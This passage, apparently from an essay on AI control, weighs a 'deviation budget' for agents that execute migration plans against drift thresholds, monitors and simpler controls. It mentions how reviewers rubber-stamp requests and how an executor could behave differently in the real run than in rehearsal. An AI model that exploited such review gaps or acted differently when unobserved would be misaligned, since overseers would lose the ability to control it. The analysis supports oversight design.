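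This guarantees that the executor cannot go more than 10 points from the original plan unless the managers approve it. The guarantee holds if the point values obey the triangle inequality, the executor cannot approve its own plans, and the managers understand what they approve. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces a large amount of context under time pressure may approve a request without examining it. A list of differences from the original plan would be quicker to read than the whole log, and harder to approve without scrutiny than a list of differences from last week's revision.

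Counting every change against the budget also discourages people from correcting a bad plan. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents can do worse with a poor plan than with no plan. If the managers learn that the original plan was wrong about the date format, they should be able to make the corrected plan the new baseline, with the old total still on record.

### Halted work and simpler controls

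Some of the departures that use up the budget will be improvements. On easy problems, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault and went straight to the patch. Liu and colleagues tested four models. Without a plan, each fixed 11 to 34 problems that it had failed to fix with one, though only 4 to 16 of these per model held up in repeated runs. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, which then kept rejecting its patches. All four models still fixed more problems overall with the standard plan.

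Stricter limits also halt more harmless runs. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that a tight threshold for drift puts sound agents in quarantine, while a loose one delays the discovery of real drift. It therefore places an agent under review when its drift is up to one and a half times the threshold, and uses the stronger response only above that. This separated good agents from bad ones cleanly, but only in a simulation. Lin and colleagues report that, in a live test of guardrails, their method balanced safety and usefulness best among those compared. It had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agents' usefulness. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions.

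The value of the pauses depends on what they prevent. If a pause costs the company €300 in staff time and a failed migration costs €10,000, the budget saves money when more than 3% of pauses prevent a failure. It would probably never save money on a cheap task that is easy to repeat.

Several simpler controls are worth trying before a budget. Software can make the executor follow the structure of its plan instead of counting departures against a budget. When Oota and colleagues did this, success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software problems. Part of the gain on household tasks may come from extra attempts, because the best method there tried several plans and kept the most promising result. Liu and colleagues found that even repeating the plan to the agent every five steps raised success for all the models they tested.

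For a migration, the company can also rehearse on a copy of the database, test the backup itself, withhold permission to delete, and have a person approve the final switch. These measures protect against the wrong date format and the untested backup, which the deviation budget misses. They are less effective against forty small changes that each look reasonable, especially if the rehearsal goes well and the executor behaves differently in the real run.

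A plain count of departures would cover much of that gap without any argument over weights. If the executor had to pause after its tenth departure of any size, the run with forty small deviations would stop at step 10. The four accounts are more useful for longer and less predictable work, where nobody can write the steps into software in advance and pausing after every ten departures would take up most of the managers' time.
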